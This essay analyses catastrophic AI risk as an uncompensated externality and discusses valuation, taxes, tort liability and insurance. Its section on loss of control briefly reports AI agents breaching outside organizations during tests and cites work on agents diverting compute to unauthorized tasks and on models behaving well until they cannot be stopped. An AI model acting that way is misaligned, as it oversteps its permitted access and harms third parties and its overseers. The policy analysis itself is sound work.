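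A developer's insiders would bear very little of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has 10,000 insiders, the world has 8 billion people, and a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is 8 million, of which 10, or one in every 800,000, are insiders. Insiders who cared only about themselves and their colleagues would take those 10 deaths into account and ignore the other 7,999,990.

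Insiders also receive more of the gains. If the release would make each of them a million dollars richer, some might accept a one-in-1,000 chance of death, just as some people take dangerous jobs for higher pay. Everyone else would face the same risk without receiving the money or agreeing to the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a model in which a firm that fully counts its own ruin still releases too early because it ignores its rival's losses. The model has only two players, so it leaves out nearly everyone at risk.

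Insiders aren't necessarily so selfish. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then researchers at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that the people who run AI companies care about what their products do to others. The paper treats companies as purely profit-driven only to study a kind of worst case. If a developer's managers valued every stranger's life as highly as their own, the developer would behave as though it bore the whole cost. It would still have Heath's duty, but it would be fulfilling it.

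The argument from a shared fate is even weaker for catastrophes short of extinction. An engineered pandemic might kill a tenth of humanity and spare most insiders, who could probably afford better protection than most people.

Many of the people at risk are also customers, as in Endörfer and Larue's example of a polluting firm whose customers live downstream. Customers agree to their purchases and benefit from them, but each purchase can still harm everyone else. If a customer's use of a model slightly raises the risk of extinction, she is only one of the roughly eight billion people it endangers. Cancelling her subscription would not protect her from the risk created by everyone else's use.

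Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. They class harm to people who are not customers as a negative externality. The same person could be both a customer and a third party, since someone who owned one of these cars could also be hit by another one while crossing the road.

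Buying an AI system doesn't prove that the customer accepted the risk to herself. Askell and colleagues argue that customers will find it hard to judge the safety of complex AI systems, so they can't adjust what they are willing to pay. The price may then leave out some of the danger even to the buyer. That would be an information failure rather than an externality, but under Heath's theory, firms may not exploit either.

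### Harm that may never occur

A developer may run a risk for years without hurting anybody. If no harm results, it could say that it has imposed no cost.

Ordinary dangers suggest that a risk can be an externality before it causes any harm. A house next to an explosives depot will probably sell for less than the same house elsewhere, even if the depot has never exploded, because buyers want compensation for the danger. If a country had 1,000 such depots, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding in a given year, it should expect about one explosion a year. Nearly all the owners could truthfully say that their own depots had harmed nobody, but an explosion at one depot would show that the risk had been real. A rule that counted only actual harm would also leave a firm free to take any risk until the harm occurred, when a duty to be careful would come too late to prevent it.

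Faivre and Cen add that the possibility of catastrophe does harm even if the catastrophe never comes, because people live in fear and society spends money responding to the risk. Spending on precautions is a good example of an external cost. If a new model makes cyberattacks easier, a hospital may have to pay for better security whether or not anyone attacks it. Fear is more doubtful evidence of an externality, since a rumour can make people afraid of a harmless product. Arrow similarly asks whether everything people care about, including other people's private behaviour, should count as an externality. Fear should probably count only to the extent that the danger is real.

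Extinction poses a further problem because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, and the Kaldor–Hicks standard depends on whether the winners could compensate the losers. No sum of money could compensate everyone for dying. But people do accept money for small risks of death, so the comparison has to take place before the outcome is known. The test is then whether those who stand to gain from a release could pay everyone else enough to accept the added risk. If they couldn't, the release fails the standard even if it turns out not to cause extinction.

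The developer can also bear the cost in advance, by paying for safeguards or giving up profits. Tan argues that even liability could deter developers, although no court could enforce it after extinction. A developer can't know whether a failure would kill everyone or leave survivors to sue, and the same precautions make both outcomes less likely. The deterrent would be weaker for a developer that expected only complete success or extinction.

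Experts also disagree about the probabilities. Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic harm inherently speculative, and a developer may sincerely believe that its model is safe. But Arrow shows that people can trade in risk even if each acts on a different estimate, and that the result can still be Pareto-efficient when judged by each party's own estimate. Disagreement can even make a deal easier, because a developer that thinks a catastrophe almost impossible should expect a promise of compensation to cost it little, while a worried neighbour would value the promise highly.

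Other obstacles also prevent such deals. Arrow explains that a contract can't depend on an event if one of the parties can't tell whether it has occurred. After a pandemic, for example, investigators might never find out whether an AI model helped design the pathogen. So the market in risk would be missing even if everyone agreed on the odds.

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe mainly disagree about how large the external cost is. They disagree about whether there is a relevant externality only when some reasonable estimates are so low that no precaution would be worth its cost. An estimate would have to be extremely low to rule out even a very cheap precaution.

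### Future people

Some catastrophic risks are also existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Faivre and Cen include future generations among those who bear the risks of frontier AI. People who do not yet exist can't negotiate with a developer, however easy negotiation becomes, so Coase's private solution is impossible for them. Arrow notes that markets for most future transactions are missing even among people alive today.

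A catastrophe that humanity survived could leave later generations with a lasting disease or a poisoned environment. Their losses look like ordinary external costs that arrive late, as some costs of carbon emissions do. But a large event changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born after a catastrophe would be different individuals from those who would have been born without it. Someone born into the damaged world could hardly say that the catastrophe had made her worse off, since she would otherwise never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

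This doesn't excuse every harm to future people. If a firm buries toxic waste and the container leaks a hundred years later, it injures children who are alive by then and would otherwise be healthy. A pathogen that escapes long after somebody made it harms its victims in the same way. The difficulty applies mainly to damage that is already part of the world when a person is born.

Extinction is harder still, because the people it would prevent from existing would never be there to suffer a loss, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence would be bad. Pareto efficiency compares how well off people are in different states, and it gives no clear guidance on people who exist in only one of them. A developer doesn't have to settle this question to know it is creating an externality, because 8 billion living people already bear the risk. But the answer could greatly change the size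 of the cost, so an estimate should list separately any assumptions about people who might never exist.

### When external benefits offset the risk

Developers also create benefits that they can't charge for. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. His figure is an average across many industries, and a few powerful AI companies might keep a larger share. But if AI is roughly similar, a developer's profits from a successful model are much smaller than the model's benefits to society.

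Only some of this uncaptured value is an external benefit in the strict sense. If a laboratory learns a new method from a developer's published research, its gain is an externality because it didn't buy anything. A customer who pays $20 for a service they would have paid $100 for also gains, but through an ordinary purchase. Both gains count in deciding whether a release does more good than harm.

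An invented example shows what the benefits of a model can and can't justify. The model produces benefits worth 100 units, of which the developer keeps 2 as profit and other people receive 98. Releasing it now creates an expected harm of 10 to others. A safeguard costing 1 would halve that harm. Waiting a year would also halve it, but would reduce the benefits by 1 for the developer and 20 for other people.

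| Choice | Developer's profit | Benefits to others | Expected harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 | 98 | 10 | 90 |
| Release now with the safeguard | 1 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| Release in a year | 1 | 78 | 5 | 74 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The benefits to others easily justify releasing this model, but not leaving out the safeguard, because other people receive the same 98 units with it. A developer that thought only of profit would still leave it out to save 1 unit. The delay, by contrast, would take away 20 units of benefit to prevent 5 units of harm. If no safeguard were available, waiting a year would be better than releasing now only if the expected harm of an immediate release were above 42 units.

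External benefits therefore count against a precaution only to the extent that the precaution would reduce them. A developer can cite the diseases its model may cure as a reason not to wait ten years, but not as a reason to guard the model poorly against theft.

The net figure also doesn't show who receives the benefits. A patient with a fatal illness might accept some risk of catastrophe if AI could speed up the search for a cure. A healthy young farmer without internet access has much more to lose and may gain very little. The benefits would offset the risk if everyone exposed to it stood to gain more, in expectation, than she stood to lose. This is more plausible for a model that produced cheap vaccines for the whole world than for one that mostly saved time for office workers.

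If the gains and risks fall on different people, the release may still pass the Kaldor–Hicks standard, but the losers bear an external cost unless the winners actually compensate them. Under Endörfer and Larue's proposal, the test is whether each person could accept the burdens in view of the benefits. This test would give the farmer's objection more weight than simply adding up gains and losses does.

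### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

A developer could accept that AI risk is an external cost but blame somebody else for it. Who is responsible depends on how the catastrophe happens. Askell and colleagues separate accidents, in which a system fails to work as intended, from misuse, in which somebody uses it to cause harm. Faivre and Cen give loss of control and severe misuse as the main routes to catastrophe.

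A customer might deliberately misuse a model to design a pathogen. The customer deserves most of the blame, but the developer may still have made an attack more likely by selling access. The developer's contribution is the difference between the risk with its model and the risk without it. That difference is small if the attacker could have found the same help in a library or a rival's product, and much larger if the model supplied a missing step.

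Berta reports that some economists reserve the word externality for unintended side effects. On that usage, an attack using an AI model is a crime, but the danger created by selling the model is an externality, because the developer doesn't intend it. Few people would say that kitchen knife makers profit from a market failure, even though murderers use their products. A knife, however, can kill only a few people at a time, and its maker has no practical way to supervise customers. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. The law can punish the attacker, but the attacker will never have enough money to pay for mass death.

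By Coase's reasoning, the right restraint is the one that avoids the more serious harm. The developer can often act more cheaply than the potential victims, but it may have too little reason to do so. Askell and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition company that sincerely wants to prevent misuse but may find that safeguards cost more than they bring in if nobody holds it liable. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition, including rules that would make companies invest in reducing its risks.

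Accidents often involve decisions by both the developer and the customer. Suppose a power company lets a model control part of its network, and the model fails and causes a long blackout. If the developer knew about the fault and didn't disclose it, much of the external cost comes from the developer's decision. If the developer gave a clear warning and the power company ignored it, more of the cost comes from the power company's decision. In either case, the households that lost power bear an external cost, less any compensation the companies pay them.

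Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its operators did not direct and cannot stop. The model can't own property or pay damages, so blaming it would leave the victims to bear the whole loss. The harm depended on decisions by the people who chose to build the model, run it and connect it to other systems. Of the three routes, this one is most like factory smoke, because the harm comes directly from the developer's own operations and not through a customer's crime.

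In 2026, models under test imposed small costs of this kind on outside organizations. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic, another AI developer, had disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic and are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But the organizations had not agreed to take part in the tests, and whatever they spent on investigation and repairs was an external cost unless the developers repaid it. A duty that began only when a developer sold its model would not have covered these breaches, because they happened during testing.

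## How to estimate the cost that goes unpriced

Under Heath's theory, how far a developer should reduce a risk depends on how much the people exposed would value each further reduction. Unpriced risk is the part of an activity's expected harm that the people who profit from the activity do not pay for. To estimate it, an analyst chooses a scenario, such as terrorists starting a pandemic with a model's help, and judges how much the developer's decision raises its probability. The analyst then multiplies that increase by the number of deaths and by a monetary value per death, and subtracts whatever the developer already pays through taxes, liability or insurance.

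The usual value for each death is the value of a statistical life, the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $120 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer these amounts from people's choices, such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay.

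### A worked case

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose releasing a model adds a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, and at $12 million a life, the expected cost is $12 billion. The table also shows the expected cost for probabilities ten times lower and ten times higher, and for two other values of life.

| Added probability | $10 million a life | $12 million a life | $14.2 million a life |
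|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $12 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $120 billion | $142 billion |

The highest value in the table is the current official one from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated for prices and incomes. The official value was $9.1 million in 2012. Replacing the lowest value in the table with the highest raises the cost by 42 percent, while replacing the lowest probability with the highest raises it a hundredfold. Although death would be no smaller a loss to them, most of the world's people would pay less for safety than Americans because they earn less, which would lower a worldwide estimate.

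Because the range is so wide, it can help to work backwards from a particular precaution. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would remove a tenth of the added risk of a catastrophe that would cost $12 trillion. The safeguard is worth its price if the added probability of the catastrophe is above about 1 in 12,000. Every probability in the table is higher than that.

Leaving an uncertain harm out of the sum is a worse response to a range of estimates. The US Environmental Protection Agency did this in January 2026 for two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency called its past valuations of avoided deaths too uncertain and stopped putting a monetary value on them, while still counting what the rules cost industry. The agency says it still considers the health effects. But a harm without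 a figure counts as zero in any comparison in dollars, and zero is itself an estimate, almost certainly a wrong one. Joseph Goffman, a former agency official, told Bloomberg that the agency could have given a range instead.

### What economists have derived for AI

The economist Charles Jones considers spending by society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He imagines a typical American who divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. In his baseline case, the danger arrives after ten years and has a probability of 1 percent if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. This case values survival at $10 million per person, about 180 times a year's consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

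She should keep spending on safety until the expected survival another dollar buys is worth no more than the consumption it would buy. Jones shows that the ratio of safety spending to consumption is then the product of the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, the remaining risk, and the value of life in years of consumption. With deliberately low inputs, this is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. The full baseline solution is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which only lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

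Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). These results depend on the ranges Jones chose. Nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys, and that input determines the result in many of the runs.

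If the initial risk is 0.1 percent and the other baseline inputs stay the same, the best level of spending is zero. Even so, by Jones's own formula, the typical American would still give up about 6 percent of a year's GDP per person to eliminate the removable half of that risk. She spends nothing because, on his assumptions, the money would buy too little safety. A risk can therefore be very costly and also expensive to reduce once it exists, in which case it may be cheaper not to create it. Jones does not consider that option here because he assumes society will develop AI. In earlier work, he found that people might accept relatively large risks of extinction if AI also lowered mortality from other causes.

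Other economists reach similarly large figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate how much of its consumption society should be willing to give up every year, forever, to have AI that is certain to go well instead of risky AI. Even at a 1 percent risk, their answer is at least 10 percent. In their baseline, they assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, which makes survival unusually valuable, and that the payment removes all of the risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special weight on the far future.

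These figures suggest that the total cost is large enough to matter even on modest assumptions, but they don't give any single company's share. Calculating that share requires knowing how much risk each developer adds. Jones calls the externalities of the AI laboratories "huge" and asks whether governments should tax the chips used in AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Taxing a harm that has never occurred

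A Pigouvian tax on an activity is a charge per unit equal to the external cost of the last unit. The charge of 40 per unit in the invented monopoly market was one. If the rate is right, those who cause the harm have the same reason to avoid it as those who suffer it. A rate that is too low leaves some of the harm unpriced. A government that charged $1.2 billion for the model in the worked case, when the true expected cost was $12 billion, would leave $10.8 billion unpriced.

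Faivre and Cen apply this idea to AI. They want to tax something that officials can measure, that tracks the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce. Data centres' use of water and electricity easily meets these criteria, because utilities already meter it, but catastrophic risk does not meet them as easily. A government could tax computing power, but two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same even if only one of them guarded its model against theft. Credits for meeting safety benchmarks, which Faivre and Cen also discuss, would restore some of the incentive to reduce risk if the benchmarks measured the danger well.

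Setting the tax rate is harder still. Officials taxing smoke can compare illness in smoky and clean districts and correct the rate as evidence comes in. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so they have no comparable record for AI, and the first correction might come after a million deaths. Faivre and Cen accept that the right rate for many harms is unknown and point out that a tax has other uses. It can pay for oversight even at a rate that is plainly too low. They report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to receive up to $10 million for 2026. That is far less than any of Jones's figures, though it is only one part of what the world spends on AI safety.

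Taxing harm only after it occurs might avoid the problem of the rate, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why this fails when a developer is privately more optimistic than the public. Suppose the public puts the probability of the million-death catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the developer puts it at 0.01 percent. Even if the developer could pay a tax equal to the full $12 trillion, it would expect the tax to cost only $1.2 billion. The government could multiply the tax by ten to offset this optimism, but only if it knew what the developer believed.

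Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxing expected harm also fails in their model. The developer's beliefs about the risk also affect whether it tries the product on a limited group before a full release. They propose that a regulator either permit release or require a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They say the economist Joshua Gans reached the opposite conclusion, that a tax set in advance can work perfectly, in a model without these private differences in belief.

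The proposal suits harms that appear quickly and among a small number of users, like fraud. A trial with 10,000 honest users would reveal very little about a 0.1 percent chance that one terrorist succeeds. It might still show what the model can do, which is some evidence of how dangerous it is.

A tax can also have side effects that depend on how industries interact. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorized tasks, which raises the chance of a loss to everyone. Each investor accounts for its own exposure to that loss but treats the probability as fixed, so a one-sector economy can have too much AI capacity. In the paper's two-sector example, however, a small charge on capacity raises welfare when applied to one sector but lowers it when applied to the other, because prices shift and change how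 the agents in both sectors behave.

### When the largest losses dominate

The worked case used a single scenario, but a model that could cause a million deaths might also cause two million, or a billion. Suppose that a million deaths has a probability of 0.1 percent and that each doubling of the death toll halves the probability. Two million deaths then has a probability of 0.05 percent, which again gives 1,000 expected deaths and an expected cost of $12 billion. Every further doubling adds another $12 billion, so the expected cost would be infinite if the doublings never stopped.

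*The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2022) uses the St Petersburg paradox to introduce the limits of expected value. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play.

The best-known version of this problem is the dismal theorem, from the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 article on climate change. He argued that when people have little data on a danger, they should use probabilities with a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. He also made the standard assumption that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as a person approaches having nothing. In one common version, each halving of consumption doubles the loss of welfare, so the expected loss can grow forever, as the death toll did. Weitzman concluded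 that society would give up an unlimited share of what it has today for a little more security in the worst future. Cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer, because any precaution that helps at all seems worth any price.

The main reply, which William Nordhaus made in detail, is that the theorem needs special assumptions and that its assumption about welfare is implausible. If ruin were infinitely bad, people would give up almost everything they own to reduce its probability even slightly, but they don't. The theorem doesn't apply to Jones's model because the model values extinction at a finite loss of $10 million per person. Losses are also limited in the example of the doubling death toll. After 13 doublings, a million deaths becomes about 8 billion, which is everyone, so the total expected cost is 14 × $12 billion, or $168 billion.

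The reply makes the total finite, but the total still depends heavily on the shape of the tail. It would be about $24 billion if each doubling were a quarter as likely as the one before, and about $7 trillion if each were three-quarters as likely. These figures count only people now alive. The chance of exactly a million deaths is the same in all three versions, and no existing data could distinguish between them. Anyone who reports a single total has therefore mostly reported a guess about the tail, even though the method has not broken down in Weitzman's sense.

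Another remedy Naudé mentions is to ignore very small probabilities. This prevents what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising an enormous reward that he will almost certainly never deliver. But the rule gives companies a loophole. If anything below 1 in 10,000 counts as zero, a developer could make 100 separate releases that each carried a risk of 1 in 11,000 and claim to have endangered nobody, although the combined risk would be about 0.9 percent.

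### Where the probabilities come from

Published estimates come from surveys of researchers, from panels of forecasters and from developers themselves. Jones relies on an October 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published in leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between June and October 2022 in which subject experts debated with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a widely reported figure at a public event in September 2025.

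| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
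| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% (median) |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

The answers are hard to compare because the questions differ. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, and Amodei's phrase could cover almost any disaster. The survey's wording also affected its results. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet the group asked about loss of control gave a higher median.

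Each source has its own bias. Researchers know the technology but have no proven skill at long-range forecasting, and those who are worried may be more likely to respond. Superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but they may not be as accurate about events decades away. Both groups in the tournament made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, so they could not take account of what AI has done since. Developers have the best private evidence and the strongest interest in the answer, but it isn't obvious whether that interest leads them to understate or overstate the risk in public, since a frightening estimate can also advertise a powerful product.

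A more serious difficulty is that the estimates in the table cover the risk from AI as a whole, while the worked case needs the risk that one release adds. If 50 releases contributed equally to a total of 5 percent, each would add about 0.1 percent; if there were 500, each would add about 0.01 percent. Equal shares simplify the arithmetic, but one careless release could account for most of the danger, and a developer's decision may also change what its rivals do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the danger as depending on how firms divide their resources between speed and safety, so an estimate for one market structure may be wrong for another.

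Developers sometimes assess the risk of a single model, which is closer to what the calculation requires, but they tend to describe it in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 called the risk very low but not completely negligible. One reader could take this to mean 1 percent and another 0.01 percent, which are the two ends of the range in the first table.

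### Which estimate a manager may act on

A manager with several credible estimates of the probability should usually average them rather than take the middle one, because expected cost rises in proportion to the probability. Suppose she considers 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent equally credible. Their average is 0.37 percent, which puts the expected cost of the release at about $44 billion, compared with $12 billion using the middle estimate. If a year's delay would halve the risk and cost everyone $20 billion in lost benefits, waiting is narrowly better using the average, because it reduces the expected cost by about $22 billion. Using the middle estimate, the reduction is only $6 billion, so she would release now.

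Her own estimate may be far below all three. She may be right, since developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. But there are two reasons to distrust a low estimate from her. She profits if it is correct, or at least if people believe it. And if many groups judge the same danger honestly but imperfectly, the ones that go ahead will tend to be those that underestimated it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A developer whose estimate is much lower than those of informed people with nothing at stake should probably raise it some way towards theirs.

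Whether sincere disbelief excuses a firm is partly a question about blame. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of his doubts, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford held that the owner was guilty of their deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence before him. Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. On the same reasoning, a developer that never looked for dangerous abilities in its model, or dismissed the staff who found them, is not excused by believing the model was harmless. Endörfer and Larue's proposal implies the same, since it covers market failures that a firm should have known about.

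A developer that investigated thoroughly, invited critics to check its work and still thought the risk minute would deserve much less blame if it turned out to be wrong. But its confidence doesn't settle what it may do in the meantime, because whether other people bear an uncompensated risk depends on the evidence about the model. Suppose the developer puts the added probability at 0.001 percent while independent estimates run from 0.01 to 1 percent. The $100 million safeguard is worth only $12 million by the developer's figure but $120 million by the lowest independent one, so the developer should install it. Reasonable people could disagree about a costly delay whose benefits exceed its costs only on the higher estimates, and the developer owes the public an argument that someone without shares in the company could accept.

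## How much of the cost law, liability and insurance charge to developers

The law can require a developer to pay for risk, reduce it, or only report it. A developer that complies fully may still pay nothing for the risk that remains, just as a factory that has fitted every required filter may pay nothing for the smoke that still reaches its neighbours.

### What victims would have to prove

Developers would pay mainly through tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them. The usual rule is negligence, which requires victims to show that the developer failed to take a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. In the worked case, a $100 million safeguard removed a tenth of an expected harm of $12 billion. If a court decided that reasonable care required only that safeguard, a developer that installed it would owe nothing for the remaining $10.8 billion, even if it could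 afford to pay.

Courts also have little guidance on what a reasonable AI developer does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against relying on tort law, points out that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce almost no precedent.

Strict liability makes defendants pay for the harm they cause, no matter how careful they were. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the main advocate of using tort law against catastrophic AI risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of such activities, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI in much the same way.

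Under either rule, victims must prove that the developer caused their harm. Even if they could show that terrorists made a pathogen with the developer's model, the developer could reply that the terrorists would have succeeded without it. Under negligence, victims must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. A safeguard that stops one catastrophe in ten probably would not have stopped the one that occurred, so a developer that left it out might owe nothing unless the evidence shows otherwise.

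Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to prove which defendant caused an injury. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California let women injured by the drug DES collect from its makers in proportion to market share, because the women could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. This approach suits identical pills better than AI models, since some models may be far more dangerous than others.

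### Damages larger than the company

Even if the victims could prove everything, no company could pay for the $12 trillion of harm that the catastrophe in the worked case would do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when an injurer can't pay everything it owes. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly as he would treat one of $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might then spend too little on safety.

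A developer worth $50 billion that adds a 0.1 percent chance of the catastrophe therefore faces an expected liability of $50 million, or about 0.4 percent of the expected harm. The table compares this developer with one worth $1 trillion, assuming that liability is strict and that victims always win their cases.

| | Worth $50 billion | Worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability | $50 million | $1 billion |
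| Share of the $12 billion expected harm | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Number of deaths the company could pay for | about 4,200 | about 83,000 |
| Liability avoided by installing the $100 million safeguard | $5 million | $100 million |

The safeguard is worth $1.2 billion to the public. The smaller company would save only $5 million by installing it, and the larger one would just break even.

Shavell shows that negligence liability can give a company with too few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a company that takes proper care isn't liable. If a careless developer were liable for the whole catastrophe, the smaller company would avoid $50 million of expected liability by installing the safeguard, so it would install one that cost $20 million but not one that cost $100 million. This advantage depends on courts knowing what proper care is and not asking whether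 the missing safeguard would have made a difference.

The column for the larger company is plausible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. However, most of that value consists of profits that investors hope for, and few investors would still expect those profits after a catastrophe. Other creditors might also compete with the victims for what was left. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* reports that Anthropic has made computing commitments of more than $800 billion. The victims might therefore collect far less than $1 trillion.

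One remedy is to let only companies with enough assets take part. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out companies that ought to take part. A rule that a developer must own $12 trillion would exclude every developer, including one willing and able to pay for the expected harm of $12 billion.

### Weil's proposal to charge before the catastrophe

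Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts make developers pay in advance for disasters after which compensation would not be feasible, since these disasters account for most of the expected harm. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took.

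Suppose a release will probably lead to ten smaller incidents, each causing $10 million in damage, and that precautions against them would reduce the catastrophic risk equally well. Courts could charge the developer for the whole $12 billion by adding $1.2 billion to each award. A company worth $50 billion could pay that, and the prospect would make the $100 million safeguard look cheap.

This works only if smaller incidents are common enough. If there were a one-in-ten chance of a single incident, the punitive award would have to be $120 billion, which the same company could not pay. Some catastrophes might also come without warning, for instance if a model behaved well until nobody could stop it.

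*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues more generally that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. It also objects that courts would have to estimate the correlation case by case, that developers would get only an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix, and that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The constitutional problem is serious, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. At nine times the compensatory damages, each $10 million incident would lead to $90 million in punitive damages. The total for all ten incidents would be $900 million, or 7.5 percent of the expected harm.

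Liability might also teach developers to prevent small incidents without preventing a catastrophe. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that it could lead companies to eliminate warning shots while doing little about the larger danger. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. A fraud that the developer could have prevented by blocking one phrase would justify little or no punitive damages, but the damages could be large if better security against theft would have prevented both the incident and a possible catastrophe. This condition is right in principle, but juries would have to estimate how much a precaution reduces the uninsurable risk, which is another quantity that nobody has measured.

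Weil says his description of current law is hardly contested but his prescriptions are controversial. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. His proposal now also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave in February.

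### The nuclear precedent

The United States has dealt with uninsurable disasters before. Private companies would not build nuclear power plants without protection from ruinous lawsuits, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each site must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor. Together these layers come to about $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing above that, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

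In return, victims of a serious accident don't have to prove negligence, and they claim against a single fund instead of working out which supplier was at fault. Because all operators pay for any one operator's accident, each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) treats the arrangement as a precedent for AI and recommends strict but limited liability for developers, with compulsory insurance.

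A fund of $16 billion would pay for about 1,300 deaths at $12 million each. For the $12 trillion catastrophe, AI developers would face an expected charge of $16 million, less than the $50 million that the smaller company already faces if victims can prove their case. The nuclear model would make compensation for moderate accidents much more certain, but a $16 billion cap would leave nearly all the catastrophic risk unpriced. A pool would also be weaker with a handful of leading AI developers than with more than 90 reactors.

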